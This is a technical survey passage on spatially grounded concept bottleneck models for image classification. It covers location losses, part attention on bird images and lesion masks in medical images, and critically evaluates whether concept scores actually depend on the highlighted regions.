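where d is the length of the vectors. The score of concept j is its average weight over the N patches, γⱼ = (1/N) Σₙ αₙⱼ, and the class scores are weighted sums of the γⱼ. The label therefore depends on the image only through the concept scores, as in a CBM. The map is also part of the computation, since its average is the score. Concepts that describe the whole bird, such as its shape, go through a second module that uses a single token for the entire image.

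The location loss is the sum of (αₙⱼ − hₙⱼ)² over all patches and concepts. The model identified 88.0% of the birds in CUB with this loss and 76.9% without it. (The paper's text gives the gain as 8.2 points, but the figures in its table differ by 11.1.) This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing where the parts are, because the target hₙⱼ also encodes which concepts the image contains. The version trained without the loss therefore had no concept labels.

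Rigotti and colleagues also checked whether the attention weights matter to the prediction. They started from an empty image and inserted patches in order of their highest attention weight for any concept. The chance of recognising the species reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 when they inserted patches in random order. The ranking contains useful information, but a ranking that only put the bird before the background would also do well. The test measures the species prediction, so it can't show whether the prediction of a tail concept depends on the tail.

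In a separate example, recolouring a red cardinal blue moved attention from "red forehead" to "blue forehead" and changed the model's answer to indigo bunting. A model that predicted the forehead's colour from the bird's breast could have given the same result.

### One attention map for each body part

Ramachandram's part-factorized CBM combines a location loss with a fixed rule for which features each concept head receives. A frozen copy of DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer, computes one token for each of the 1,024 patches. The trainable part works in five steps.

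1. A foreground gate, which is a small network, gives each patch n a value gₙ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be on the bird. Its training target can come from the bird's bounding box. In the version with the best pointing accuracy, it comes instead from a rough foreground map computed from the DINOv3 features.

2. Twelve learned vectors, called part queries, each look for one body part. CUB's 15 keypoints become 12 parts because the model merges the left and right eyes, legs and wings. For part p and patch n, the match is

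   sₚₙ = qₚ · kₙ / √d + log(gₙ + ε) − ‖φₙ − μₚ‖² / (2σₚ²)

   where qₚ is the part query, kₙ comes from the patch token, φₙ is the patch's position on the grid and ε is a tiny constant. A softmax over the patches turns the matches into attention weights aₚₙ that add up to 1. Adding log gₙ before the softmax has the same effect as multiplying a patch's weight by gₙ, so background patches receive almost none.

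3. The last term in the formula is the Gaussian prior. It lowers the match for patches far from an expected position μₚ, which starts at the average keypoint position of that part in the annotated training images. The width σₚ starts at five patches. Training adjusts both, but they are the same for every image.

4. The model adds up the patch features, weighted by aₚₙ, to get one token per part. A fixed table then assigns 293 of the 312 CUB attributes to a part, and each concept head receives only that part's token. The other 19 attributes describe overall size and shape, so they use a separate query that may attend to the whole bird.

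5. The centroid alignment loss compares the average position of a part's attention, mₚ = Σₙ aₚₙ φₙ, with the part's keypoint. It applies only to annotated images, and only to parts that are visible in them.

A linear label predictor then computes the species from the concept scores. Ramachandram first trained the concepts alone for 10 epochs, then trained everything except DINOv3 jointly for 90 epochs. This gave higher species and pointing accuracy than a sequential version. In the joint stage, the attention layers and concept heads had a tenth of the label predictor's learning rate. Without this lower rate, the label loss made the foreground gate useless.

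The concept labels are CUB's annotations for the individual image, weighted by the annotator's certainty, with guesses given zero weight. This removes much of the reward for inferring a hidden tail's colour from the species. Hidden parts still cause a problem because the attention weights for a part always add up to 1. When a branch hides the tail, the tail query has to attend to something else, and the tail heads receive a token built from that. The alignment loss doesn't correct this because the part isn't visible.

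### How many annotated birds it takes

Ramachandram varied the number of training images whose keypoints the alignment loss could use. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Images with keypoints | Share of training images (%) | Pointing accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 86.4 |
| 27 | 0.5 | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| 54 | 1 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| 269 | 5 | 65.6 | 88.8 |
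| 539 | 10 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| 1,348 | 25 | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| 2,697 | 50 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| 5,394 | 100 | 70.4 | 88.9 |

With 27 annotated images, the model reaches three-quarters of the pointing accuracy it gets with all 5,394. Those 27 images can cover at most 27 of the 200 species, so the queries must have learned what a tail or a beak looks like across species. The pretrained features probably make this easy. To apply the method to another kind of animal, someone could mark the keypoints in an afternoon, but they would also need a list of parts and a table assigning each concept to a part. Ramachandram expects the method to work best when each picture shows one object in a fairly standard pose.

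The alignment loss also doesn't reduce species accuracy. With no keypoints, accuracy in the paper's table is 2.5 points below that of the fully supervised model, although the abstract states that it stays within a point. Adding keypoints for the first 27 images closes nearly all of this gap. Keypoints seem to help a little, perhaps because twelve tokens from different parts of the bird contain more information than twelve from much the same place.

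### Why the prior fails on its own

Without the alignment loss, the Gaussian prior improves pointing accuracy only slightly, from 2.9% with neither prior nor keypoints to 8.0% with the prior alone. In one validation image, the model without alignment placed its attention for both the tail and the belly near the head. With 27 annotated images, the attention moved to the correct parts.

Ramachandram explains that the prior keeps the part queries apart by giving each one its own expected position. The queries start out random, and nothing assigns one to the beak and another to the tail, so without the prior they tend to gather at the same spot, usually the middle of the bird. But an average position can't show where the tail is in a particular photograph. Birds face left in some pictures and right in others, so the average tail position is probably near the middle. The prior is also weak. At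 its initial width, it subtracts 0.5 from the match score of a patch five patches from the expected position and 2 from the score of one ten patches away, which a good match between query and token can easily outweigh.

The concept labels provide only a weak training signal for locating parts. The tail heads, for example, train on tail labels and should do best when the tail query finds the tail, but the heads can predict most attributes almost as well from the wrong place. This is also why full alignment raised the AUC of the concept scores so little.

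The alignment loss constrains only the centroid of the attention. If attention spreads evenly over the whole bird, its centroid is near the belly or the back, so the loss for those parts is already low. In two versions of the model that used bounding boxes, the centroid was on average about one patch from the keypoint. But the attention peak was within one patch of the keypoint in only 36.4% of cases in the version without the prior, and 52.2% in the version with it. A separate loss term rewards concentrated attention, but it has a small weight.

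### Lesion masks in medical images

Medical datasets rarely contain a location for each concept, but many have an outline of the lesion. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, reports that training attention with such outlines is common and gives examples from pathology, dermatology and chest X-rays. One of the X-ray models uses eye movements instead of outlines to guide attention.

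In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a CBM with 16 concepts that radiologists use to describe breast lesions. They derive two zones from each lesion's mask. They use the lesion zone, which is the mask slightly enlarged, for the concepts describing shape, margin and brightness pattern. The posterior zone is a band directly below the lesion, where the image may look unusually bright or dark because of how the lesion transmits sound. The band is as tall as the lesion, but at least 10 and at most 50 pixels.

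The model computes a 14 by 14 map for each concept and applies the sigmoid to each raw map value to get an activation Aₙ. Two losses then act on the activations. The separation loss compares the average activation inside the zone with the average outside:

L_sep = max(0, 0.1 − (A_in − A_out))

It is zero once the inside average is at least 0.1 higher. The mass loss is the share of total activation that lies outside the zone Z:

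L_mass = 1 − Σ_{n ∈ Z} Aₙ / Σₙ Aₙ

The table compares this model with the same CBM trained without the location losses. The values are averages over five train-test splits.

| Measure | Ordinary CBM | With location losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation in the lesion zone | 0.149 | 0.815 |
| Map peaks in the lesion zone | 0.211 | 0.915 |
| Share of activation in the posterior zone | 0.099 | 0.585 |
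| Map peaks in the posterior zone | 0.091 | 0.661 |
| Concept AUC | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| Diagnosis AUC | 0.869 | 0.892 |

The rise from 0.149 to 0.815 is unsurprising, because the measure is exactly one minus the mass loss, which training minimises. The AUC gains are more informative, since the location losses don't optimise AUC directly. But the gains are small compared with the variation between splits, across which the ordinary CBM's diagnosis AUC had a standard deviation of 0.040.

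A high share of activation in the zone doesn't guarantee that the score comes from the zone, even if we ignore receptive fields. The model computes each concept score by averaging the highest quarter of the raw map values, 49 out of 196, and applying the sigmoid to the result. Suppose the lesion zone covers 20 positions, each with a raw value of 8. The other 29 values in the average must come from outside the zone. If they are all −4, the score is 0.71. If they are all −6, it is 0.43, so the values outside the zone determine whether the model predicts the concept. The share of activation inside the zone is still high in both cases, 86% and 98% if all the outside positions have the same value, because the sigmoid turns both −4 and −6 into activations near zero.

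Tonmoy and colleagues also tested the effect of poor outlines by removing pixels around the edges of the training masks. They then measured the maps against zones from the original masks. Mild shrinking raised the share of activation in the lesion zone to about 0.88. With the most heavily shrunken masks, it was 0.841, still higher than with accurate ones. Tonmoy and colleagues suggest that slightly tighter masks discourage activation from spilling over the edge. Geometry alone might explain most of the increase, because a map trained to fit inside a smaller mask will fit more easily inside the original.

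Other measures did get worse as the masks shrank. The overlap between the strongest 5% of map positions and the lesion zone fell progressively from 0.689 to 0.552, and concept AUC fell from 0.771 to 0.751. The model therefore tolerates outlines that are somewhat too small. The test didn't include outlines in the wrong place, which would have been more informative about whether correct locations matter.

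In *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023) trained a skin-lesion model with eight concepts, such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. They used the lesion's outline to black out everything outside it before the image entered the network, and to compute a coherence loss that falls as the concept maps overlap more with the lesion. The loss is a modified version of the Dice coefficient, a standard measure of overlap. Their formula works out as a constant minus the share of activation inside the lesion, divided by the lesion's size, so the loss is close to the mass loss for breast ultrasound.

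Blacking out the surrounding skin affected accuracy more than the coherence loss did. For one of the three networks Patrício and colleagues tried, blacking out the skin without using the loss raised diagnostic accuracy on the Derm7pt dataset from 81.7% to 85.9%. Adding the loss gave 85.7%. The evidence that the loss improves the maps is mainly example images, in which activation is confined to the lesion only when the model uses both techniques. They also found that different networks produced similar maps for the same concept, which is unsurprising because all of them learned to match the same outline.

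*Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) compares its masks with random maps, a control that most of this work lacks. The method uses a mask to select the image features from which it learns each concept. The concept-detection score was 75.6 with masks of the whole lesion, 75.9 with random maps, and 77.4 with masks made separately for each concept. The differences are small, but they suggest that an outline of the whole lesion adds little. This makes sense because the outline is the same for every concept, so it can't help the model tell streaks from a veil.

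### Whether the score follows the map

Location supervision clearly changes which image regions a concept predictor's maps highlight. It is harder to show that it also changes the image evidence the predictor uses to compute concept scores, and there are two main reasons to doubt that it does.

Researchers usually test the same attribution map that they trained. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, measured how much this matters, using ordinary classifiers instead of CBMs. They trained small networks on pictures of handwritten digits and, separately, of clothes, with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the class in training but was random in testing. They penalized some networks for attribution inside the square, computed from either input gradients or Grad-CAM, and rewarded another for Grad-CAM attribution on the object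 itself.

The table shows accuracy on the test images and, for the digits, the percentage of the square's area that three attribution methods marked as important. LIME, one of these methods, makes altered copies of the image and fits a simple model to the network's outputs on them.

| Training | Accuracy, digits (%) | Accuracy, clothes (%) | Square marked by input gradients (%) | Square marked by Grad-CAM (%) | Square marked by LIME (%) |
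|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No location loss | 78.9 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Grad-CAM reward | 96.6 | 58.2 | 21.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |

Each penalty performs best on the attribution method used to train it. With the input-gradient penalty, input gradients suggested that the square no longer had any influence, while LIME still marked a third of it. Networks trained with this penalty were nevertheless as accurate as networks trained on pictures without squares. A location loss can therefore change what a model uses as well as its attribution maps, although the maps from the method used in training overstate the improvement.

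The reward was much less reliable. It raised accuracy on the digits but not on the clothes, presumably because a network can attend to the object and still use the square. Ramachandram's alignment loss has a similar weakness, since it increases attention to a part without preventing the network from using other regions.

The other reason for doubt is that a token at the tail's position may describe more than the tail. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this can be. It tests CUB-trained species classifiers on birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds. Two of the models, from the same group's earlier *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023), use outlines of the bird from a segmentation network. One removes the background from the input, and the other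 removes it only from the final features. Both identified about 91% of birds on normal backgrounds. On misleading ones, the model with the masked input scored 88.8% and the model with masked features scored 74.8%. Transformers without a mask scored 68.4% or 76.6%, depending on whether training had adjusted the pretrained network.

Discarding every background token did little to remove the background's influence, because the bird's tokens already contained information about the background. The experiment concerned backgrounds and species, not body parts and concepts, but information can surely spread between body parts in the same way, such as from a bird's head to its tail.

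The fixed table in the part-factorized CBM can't guarantee that a concept head uses only evidence from its own part. As Ramachandram points out, the head for a wing colour can't receive the beak's token, but the wing's token can still carry information about the beak. DINOv3 is frozen, so training can neither add information to the tokens nor remove it, and the concept heads can use any information the tokens contain.

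The problem could be worse when the whole network is trained, as in the breast-ultrasound CBM, because the easiest way to satisfy a location loss may be to move information about the old evidence to the permitted position. That model uses EfficientNet, a convolutional network with layers that average each feature over the entire image and use the averages to rescale the features at every position. Each position in its concept maps therefore receives some information about the whole image.

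A score that depends only on the right pixels may still depend on the wrong property of them. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans, computer-drawn scenes in which the relevant objects have a misleading property during training, such as a fixed colour. Supervising the maps moved them onto the relevant objects, but accuracy on test scenes without the misleading property remained at about 71%. An object's shape and colour occupy the same pixels, so no location loss can separate them. For the same reason, a location loss cannot correct a model that recognises a black tail by its forked shape.

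Neither Ramachandram nor Tonmoy and colleagues ran a removal test, which would address both doubts about the maps. Ramachandram corrected the concepts of one part at a time and found that the species prediction changed only through that part. This result follows from the design of the label predictor and doesn't involve the image.

Ramachandram also shows pictures in which the model attends to the right part but predicts the wrong colour. For one Tennessee warbler, the model assigned probabilities of at least 0.97 to three incorrect attributes of the back, nape and beak. Ramachandram attributes these mistakes to the concept heads, not to grounding. However, the pictures would look the same if a head inferred the colour from other information in the token.

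The annotation sweep would suit a removal test because its eight models differ only in how many keypoints they trained on. One could hide the tail in the input image, before DINOv3 processes it, and compare the fall in the tail scores with the fall from hiding the head. If the alignment loss changes the evidence used for the scores as well as the map, hiding the tail should lower the tail scores more, and hiding the head should lower them less, in models trained on more keypoints.

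## Training with locations supplied by other models

Few datasets come with keypoints or lesion outlines, and label-free CBMs use no human concept labels. A language model supplies the concepts by listing features that help to recognise each class. CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors, then gives each pair of image and concept a single score for how well they match, and the concept predictor learns to reproduce these scores. Nobody has marked whether a concept is present in an image or where it is.

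Other pretrained models can fill part of this gap. An open-vocabulary detector takes a phrase such as "black tail" and draws a box around whatever matches it. A segmenter outlines regions without naming them. CLIP can score a small part of the image instead of the whole image. The methods that use these models differ most in how much location information they keep for training the concept predictor.

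### Boxes reduced to yes-or-no labels

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) prompts a detector called Grounding DINO with the concepts that the language model listed for each training picture's class, and keeps the boxes with a confidence above 0.15. For each picture, a concept with a box gets the label 1 and every other concept gets 0. The method drops concepts that never get a box in any picture, including ones that no photograph could show, such as "loud music".

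The concept predictor then trains on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, using a single feature vector for the whole picture. The loss doesn't use the box coordinates, which matter only because training sometimes crops a picture to one of its boxes and sets only that box's concept to 1. Such crops ought to help, since a picture of only a tail gives the predictor no head to rely on. On CUB, though, using crops a fifth of the time changed species accuracy only from 75.7% to 75.8%, and using them every time lowered it to 72.3%. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because a concept score can come to depend on better evidence without changing species accuracy.

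The labels also depend on the class. A concept can get the label 1 only if the language model listed it for that species, so the detector can remove a concept from a picture's labels but not add one. Measured against CUB's human labels, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, and 72% of its detections were correct. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 cut the share of present concepts it found from 99% to 87%, but the share of detections that were correct stayed at 71–72%. The detector's confidence may mainly reflect how clearly the part is visible. If it measured how well the attribute matched, the higher threshold should have removed mostly false detections.

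Srivastava and colleagues also tested CUB birds pasted onto new backgrounds. VLG-CBM's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 69.8%, and an ordinary network's fell from 76.7% to 69.8%. The detector's labels therefore gave little extra protection against using the background.

They also explain why species accuracy says so little about concept scores. Suppose the concept layer has random weights and computes k scores from d features. They prove that a linear label predictor on those scores can approximate any linear classifier on the features, with an expected squared error of at most

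λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where w is the classifier's weight vector and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. To limit this effect, they compare models that use an average of only five concepts per class. Even then, a random layer identified 68.9% of CUB birds, compared with 53.5% for a label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM.

### Concepts cut out of pictures

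*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) builds its concepts from image regions. A segmenter or detector proposes regions in about 50 training images per class, and CLIP turns each cropped region into a vector. DCBM then groups the vectors, usually into 2,048 clusters, and the centre of each cluster, cⱼ, becomes a concept. The concept's name is the closest match in a list of common English words.

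To score a new picture x, however, the model uses CLIP's vector for the whole picture, f(x):

aⱼ = f(x) · cⱼ / ‖cⱼ‖²

Although the concept comes from an image region, its score isn't computed from that region. In one example, "stethoscope" was the second most important concept for a picture of an ambulance, even though the picture showed no stethoscope.

To test how well concepts were located, Prasse and colleagues placed a picture in a 2 by 2 grid with three others and measured how much of the Grad-CAM attribution for its top five concepts fell on that picture. The share was 65% for photographs of scenes and 34% for CUB birds, compared with 25% expected by chance. They expected a lower figure for birds because different species share concepts such as beak shape. The test shows which picture a concept responds to, but not which part of the bird.

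*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a model that combines Grounding DINO, a segmenter and CLIP. The model keeps image regions separate until the final prediction, which it builds from each region's contribution.

### Learning a map for each concept

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) uses CLIP to locate concepts by marking the image. It places a red circle with a 32-pixel radius at each position of a 7 by 7 grid in turn, and CLIP scores each of the 49 marked images against every concept. The circle makes CLIP's image vector depend more on the circled region, so the 49 scores for a concept form a rough map of where it appears. The paper's model, SALF-CBM, learns to reproduce these maps with one linear layer applied to the features at each grid position. It then pools each map into a single concept score.

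CLIP still receives the rest of the picture, so "black tail" may score highly because the bird is recognisably a crow. The training loss also doesn't directly constrain which position within a picture scores highest, because it compares the learned scores with CLIP's separately at each grid position, across all training pictures, and ignores their average level and scale. Only the shared linear layer links the positions.

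Benou and Riklin Raviv tested how well the maps locate whole objects. They used class names as the concepts and compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. The maps classified 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six attribution methods. Because the test used whole objects, it is weak evidence of whether a map for "black tail" would find the tail.

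*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) computes maps in a similar way but trains on human concept labels, with no target for the maps. An entropy loss encourages each position to support only a few concepts, without specifying which. The concept scores combine the maps with a comparison between each concept and the whole image, so information can reach a score without passing through its map.

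On RIVAL-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles with outlines for 18 attributes, the maps overlapped with the outlines slightly less than Grad-CAM maps from an earlier CBM called CSS did (16.2% against 17.1%). A larger share of the area they highlighted was inside the outlines (44.6% against 39.3% for CSS), but more than half was still outside them.

On CUB, replacing predicted concepts with the true ones improved SL-CBM's species predictions but worsened those of two other models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better locality. But SL-CBM also had higher concept accuracy (84%, against 59% and 69%), which could explain the difference just as well.

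### Matching patches to concepts

Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models*, use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Each image patch i has a supply θᵢ and each concept j has a demand γⱼ, and total supply equals total demand. The cost dᵢⱼ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the patch's features and the concept's text vector. The model, DOT-CBM, finds the amounts qᵢⱼ that minimise

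Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ − ε H(Q), subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼ = θᵢ and Σᵢ qᵢⱼ = γⱼ

where H(Q) is the entropy of the transport plan, and a larger ε spreads the amounts more evenly. The amounts that go to one concept form its map.

Concepts compete under this scheme because a patch on the head has a limited supply and can't serve all of them. But every concept must receive its full demand, even if it isn't in the picture. The map therefore shows the best place for a concept but not whether the concept is present, so DOT-CBM still needs ordinary concept labels to determine that.

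Xie and colleagues assign more supply to patches that resemble the whole image, which favours the foreground, and less demand to concepts that often occur with others. They also add two losses. One separates the features of different foreground patches, and the other separates the vectors of different concepts. Without these losses, patches on the same object have very similar features.

The concept score is the sigmoid of 1 − minᵢ qᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ. As printed, this formula can base the score on a different patch from the one where the map peaks. Suppose a patch on the tail has q = 0.01 and d = 0.2, for a product of 0.002, and a patch on the head has q = 0.0001 and d = 1, for a product of 0.0001. The head patch has the smaller product, so it sets the "black tail" score even though the map peaks on the tail.

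To test the maps, Xie and colleagues drew a box around each map's strongest area and compared it with the true part. On CUB, DOT-CBM had a mean average precision of 53.5%, compared with 45.2% for the next-best model and 27.0% for an ordinary CBM. The other models' maps came from Grad-CAM, which may work badly on transformers, so part of the gap may be due to Grad-CAM rather than the models. The ablation is a fairer comparison because all its versions have the same networks. The overlap with CUB's parts was 0.41 with plain similarities between patches and concepts, 0.49 with transport, 0.61 when supply and demand were also adjusted, and 0.66 when the separation losses were added.

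They also gave each bird species its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures but only 30% of the test pictures. DOT-CBM identified 49.7% of the birds, compared with 36.9% when supply and demand were uniform and 27.7% for an ordinary CBM. This is good evidence that the model relies less on the background, but it doesn't show whether the model confuses the head with the tail. *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026) describes a later version that learns the transport cost and adds penalties for the background.

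### The locality-aware CBM

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues keep the design of an ordinary CBM but use location information in the loss. A convolutional network computes features Fₙ at N = 49 positions. The model averages them, and a linear layer turns the average into a raw score lⱼ for each concept. A second linear layer predicts the class. During training, the method also makes a target map for each concept in three steps.

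1. It cuts the picture into 49 overlapping patches, and CLIP scores each patch against every concept. On CUB, the patches are 56 pixels wide in a picture of 224 pixels. CLIP receives nothing outside the patch, unlike in the red-circle method.

2. Each concept has one prototype pⱼ, a learned vector that the model can compare with Fₙ. At each position, only the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores count. The model mixes their prototypes, giving more weight to those most similar to Fₙ, and averages the mixtures over the picture. It then predicts the class from the result, and the loss for this extra prediction trains the prototypes.

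3. The target map for concept j is the cosine similarity between Fₙ and pⱼ. At each position, the method keeps only the three most similar of the seven prototypes and gives the other concepts almost no weight.

The prototypes are meant to correct CLIP's mistakes. CLIP may score one tail patch badly, but a prototype has to fit patches from many pictures, so isolated errors should average out. Jeon and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits, giving each patch its true digit and two random ones as candidates. Most prototypes still came to match their own digit. These errors were random, though. If CLIP gives "black beak" a high score on every black head, the prototype will learn to match black heads.

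The other half of the method is an influence map, which estimates how much each position contributes to a concept score. It multiplies the features at a position by the average gradient of the score:

Vₙⱼ = Σ_d Fₙ,d · (1/N) Σₘ ∂lⱼ/∂Fₘ,d

where d runs over the features and m over the positions. Because the model averages the features before a linear layer with weights wⱼ, this simplifies to Vₙⱼ = (wⱼ · Fₙ)/N. The values add up to the raw concept score, apart from a constant, so the map is an exact breakdown of the score into contributions from the 49 feature positions.

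The location loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two maps, after each has passed through a softmax:

L_local = Σⱼ KL(softmax(Vⱼ) ‖ softmax(Mⱼ))

where Vⱼ is the influence map and Mⱼ the target map for concept j. The divergence is largest when a concept's influence comes from positions where its target map is close to zero. The full loss adds L_local to the label loss and the loss for the extra prediction. No term compares the concept scores with concept labels, so only the location loss ties a score to its name.

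### Naming a concept and finding it

Jeon and colleagues compared their model with a label-free CBM and VLG-CBM on CUB, 398 kinds of animal from ImageNet, 196 car models, and the skin diseases in the Fitzpatrick17k dataset. To measure precision, they asked GPT-4o whether each of the concepts that contributed most to a prediction was present. They used the top five concepts for the ImageNet animals and the top ten for the other datasets.

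For the location tests, the researchers marked parts or lesions by hand in 300 pictures per dataset, or 100 for skin diseases. They made a Grad-CAM map for each concept and kept the area where the map's value exceeded half its maximum. Inclusion is the share of concepts for which this area contains the marked point. Overlap compares this area with a box around the part. The deletion test blacks out the box and measures how far the concept score falls, on a scale from 0 to 1.

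| Dataset | Model | Class accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Inclusion (%) | Overlap (%) | Fall after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 73.2 | 44.7 | 65.3 | 28.3 | 0.110 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 76.5 | 68.2 | 53.8 | 22.7 | 0.086 |
| CUB | Locality-aware CBM | 75.2 | 76.6 | 72.4 | 29.7 | 0.177 |
| ImageNet animals | Label-free CBM | 83.6 | 57.8 | 56.9 | 26.3 | 0.059 |
| ImageNet animals | VLG-CBM | 84.2 | 75.7 | 54.8 | 23.8 | 0.013 |
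| ImageNet animals | Locality-aware CBM | 83.6 | 76.1 | 82.4 | 28.6 | 0.098 |
| Cars | Label-free CBM | 70.2 | 59.3 | 38.3 | 18.2 | 0.037 |
| Cars | VLG-CBM | 81.3 | 68.9 | 20.9 | 11.7 | 0.073 |
| Cars | Locality-aware CBM | 79.3 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 0.156 |
| Skin diseases | Label-free CBM | 47.7 | 46.8 | 86.6 | 35.3 | 0.164 |
| Skin diseases | VLG-CBM | 51.7 | 50.5 | 64.8 | 22.1 | 0.104 |
| Skin diseases | Locality-aware CBM | 50.2 | 53.3 | 84.6 | 36.9 | 0.273 |

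VLG-CBM is much better than the label-free CBM at naming concepts that are in the picture, but its inclusion and overlap are lower on all four datasets. On cars, its maps contain the right part only 21% of the time. These low scores make sense because VLG-CBM uses the detector's boxes almost entirely to improve its labels.

The locality-aware CBM has the best precision on three datasets and the best overlap on all four. GPT-4o's judgements are lenient, because it was instructed not to be strict and to lean towards "present" when unsure, but a second test on CUB with human concept labels gave the same ranking. Precision was 62.8% for the locality-aware CBM, 55.2% for VLG-CBM and 23.7% for the label-free CBM, and inclusion was 75.8%, 51.2% and 59.8% respectively.

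### The same map in training and testing

The inclusion and overlap results overstate the improvement because the location loss trains almost the same map that these tests measure. Grad-CAM, applied to the same features, gives the influence map V with its negative values set to zero.

The deletion test, which uses no map, gives stronger evidence. The locality-aware CBM's scores fall furthest on all four datasets, and on CUB they fall about twice as far as VLG-CBM's. This suggests that the location loss changed both the maps and the image evidence that the scores depend on.

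On CUB, the scores still kept 79% of their value after deletion. With an average fall of 0.177, that implies a typical score dropped from about 0.85 to 0.68, so the model would still predict that the concept is present. A grounded score would fall to the concept's overall frequency. The skin disease scores came closer to this, falling from about 0.80 to 0.52. The influence map doesn't show the remaining dependence on other parts of the image, because each feature's receptive field is much larger than its own patch.

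The test also has no control mask over an unrelated part, so some of the larger fall could come from a general sensitivity to any blacked-out region. This is plausible because the models differ in more than the location loss. The locality-aware CBM trains its whole network, while the other two train only linear layers on fixed features. Jeon and colleagues also considered explanation quality when choosing their own model's settings, but chose the baselines' settings by accuracy alone. Training their model without L_local and repeating the deletion test with a control mask would show how much the loss contributes.

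### When the supplying model is wrong

A location loss is limited by the accuracy of its target locations, and CLIP is trained to match whole images with captions. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP may not be the best choice for detailed concepts. Their ablation on CUB supports this, since the highlighted area covered about 51% of the part's box with patches 56 pixels wide but about 44% with patches 32 pixels wide. They suggest that CLIP has trouble telling which part such a small patch shows.

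They also checked the prototypes directly. At each marked point, they looked for the part's name among the ten concepts with the most similar prototypes. They found it for 66% of points on CUB, 70% on the ImageNet animals and 84% on cars. The test is lenient, because the CUB concepts cover 12 parts, and ten random concepts would include the right part 58% of the time if concepts were spread evenly across parts. But some concepts that fit the patch, such as "solid orange feather", don't name the marked part, so the 66% may understate the true match.

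Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, that vision-language models often fail to locate concepts that combine a part and an attribute, such as "head: streamlined front profile". Their object-aware CBM returns to outlines drawn by people, but needs them for only some of the classes. For birds, the outlines cover eight kinds of part in 70 CUB species. A language model writes attributes for each part, and each attribute uses its part's outline.

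Two modules train on these outlines. One refines the map of similarities between image positions and concepts, using neighbouring positions and related concepts. The other produces a mask of the main object, because a concept describing a bird's head might also match the head of a person standing behind the bird. The model multiplies the concept map by the object mask and pools the result into a concept score. Both modules then stay fixed while a linear label predictor trains on a new dataset, which needs no outlines.

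The outlines help the model find parts. Given only part names and no information about the object, it had an overlap of 30.9% with the outlines of bird parts, compared with 4.7% for the baseline in *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*. Concepts that combine a part and an attribute are harder to locate. When the language model Llama 3 encoded these concepts, Liu and colleagues report an overlap of 19.5% on the bird species used in training and 22.9% on other species. With CLIP's own text encoder, the figures were 13.1% and 7.8%.

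A region on the right part but with the wrong attribute presumably counts as a miss, so the low figures include both wrong attributes and wrong locations. A language model produced the attributes by describing groups of species, not individual photographs. Training on the outlines can therefore teach a model where a head is, but a bird with an atypical head still gets the attributes of its species.

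## Limiting what each concept can see, and labelling each image

A location loss can move a concept's map to the right place, but the features there may still contain information about the rest of the picture. A region-restricted head scores a concept from the pixels of one region at a time, such as a small square patch or a detected ear, so nothing outside a region can affect that region's score.

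### The strongest region decides

If an image has N regions and sₙⱼ(x) is the score of concept j in region n, the score for the whole image is the largest of them:

sⱼ(x) = maxₙ sₙⱼ(x)

This step, known as max-pooling, suits concepts that take up only a small part of the image. If four patches out of a hundred lie on a black tail and score 0.9 while the others score 0, the average is 0.036 but the maximum is 0.9.

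The formula doesn't specify which region should win, however. The table gives invented "black tail" scores for three patches of one bird.

| Patch | Original photograph | Tail hidden | Tail painted white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tail | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Wing | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Image score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each patch score depends only on that patch's pixels, and the tail patch's score responds correctly to both changes. The image score stays the same because it comes from the head.

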